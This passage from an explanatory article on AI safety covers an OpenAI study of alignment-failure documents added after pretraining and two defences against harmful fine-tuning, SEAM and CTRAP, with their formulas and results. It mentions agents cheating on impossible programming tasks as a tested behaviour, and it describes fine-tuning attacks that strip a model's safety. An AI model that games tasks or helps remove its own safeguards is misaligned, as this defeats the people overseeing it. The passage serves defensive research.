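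On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. On more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared or became inconsistent. In agent tests for behavior such as cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly. In conversations, both kinds of document tended to improve alignment, and on one test the bad examples helped more. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about failures may make good behavior easier to learn later.

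OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents and added them after pretraining, so using more documents or adding them earlier might have worked better. Still, the result counts against the idea that values introduced before reinforcement learning will automatically grow with the abilities learned there. A model trained to write correct programs gets the same reward whether or not it would help someone do harm, unless the task puts correctness and harmlessness in conflict.

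### Building the coupling on purpose

Some researchers train models so that removing the safety does damage the ability. Wang and colleagues call their method SEAM, short for self-destructive language model. It uses the gradient on harmful examples, g_a, and the gradient on ordinary ones, g_b. A small training step of size η that makes harmful answers more likely moves the parameters by −η·g_a. This changes the loss on ordinary examples by about

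−η·⟨g_a, g_b⟩

Harmful training therefore damages ordinary performance only if the two gradients point in opposing directions, so SEAM minimizes

unlearning loss + a·refusal loss + b·cos(g_a, g_b)

The refusal loss trains the model to decline harmful requests. The unlearning loss makes harmful answers harder to relearn, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage. The last term makes the gradients oppose each other.

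The next table shows results when the harmful fine-tuning used different categories of harm from those in SEAM's training. Ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | None | 5.0% | 51.6% |
| Unprotected | Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| Unprotected | Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% |
| SEAM | None | 3.8% | 50.9% |
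| SEAM | Weakest | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| SEAM | Strongest | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The unprotected model lost its safety but kept nearly all its ability, as expected if training leaves the two separable. Under the strongest attack, the SEAM model lost about half its ability and no longer gave useful harmful answers.

The weakest attack compromised SEAM by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%. SEAM scored 11.7% and 49.7%. In another test, where harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise ordinary training data, SEAM kept harmfulness at 9.5%, against 76.6% for the unprotected model, and its ability barely changed. Its safety in that test was therefore durable rather than coupled to its ability.

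SEAM did not make the model less useful for legitimate purposes. Before any attack, it wrongly refused 16% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 24% for the unprotected model. Fine-tuning on harmless but sensitive requests lowered the wrongful refusal rate to 8%, and the model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts. The main drawback was that training took about three times as long with the coupling term as without it.

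Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, use a different trap. At each step, their method calculates where one harmful update would move the parameters, then trains the current model so that the updated one would collapse. With θ for the parameters and g_harm for the harmful gradient, it minimizes

alignment loss(θ) + c · collapse loss(θ − α·g_harm(θ))

The collapse loss is low when the model predicts the same fixed token regardless of the text. α is the size of the imagined update. After harmful fine-tuning, one protected model began to answer a question and then repeated the word "error".

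Yi and colleagues attacked three models with up to 500 harmful examples, or with smaller shares of harmful examples mixed into ordinary data. On average, 4.0% of the protected models' responses were harmful, compared with 25.1% after standard training and 17.5% with the best alternative defense. After ordinary fine-tuning, the protected models' accuracy stayed close to that of unprotected models, though protection lowered Qwen2 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 60.5% to 57.5%.

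The defense is sensitive to its settings. In one test, 2.2% of responses were harmful with the chosen values of c and α, but changing either one raised the share to between 6.0% and 12.2%. The defense was also weaker on Llama 2 7B, where the harmful-only attacks still produced 10.4% harmful responses on average. Alignment training took 2.8 times as long.

The evidence that ability collapses is also weaker than it is for SEAM, because it rests mainly on sample answers and loss curves. The curves are hard to interpret because Yi and colleagues treat a rising collapse loss as a sign that the trap has worked, but by their formula the loss should fall as the model collapses.

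Both methods respond only to changes in the parameters, so a jailbreak, which changes only the prompt, triggers neither. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who knows about SEAM could train on harmful data while preserving the model's ability, and whether it works on very large models.

SEAM's ablation is the most directly relevant to joint training. Without the coupling term, the model still had its refusal training and the loss that discouraged harmful answers, but harmful fine-tuning left its ability largely unaffected, so training it to refuse had not made its ability depend on refusing. Weighted sums and constraints also lack a coupling term. They score a policy's current responses, whereas SEAM and CTRAP also penalize the possible effects of a later update.
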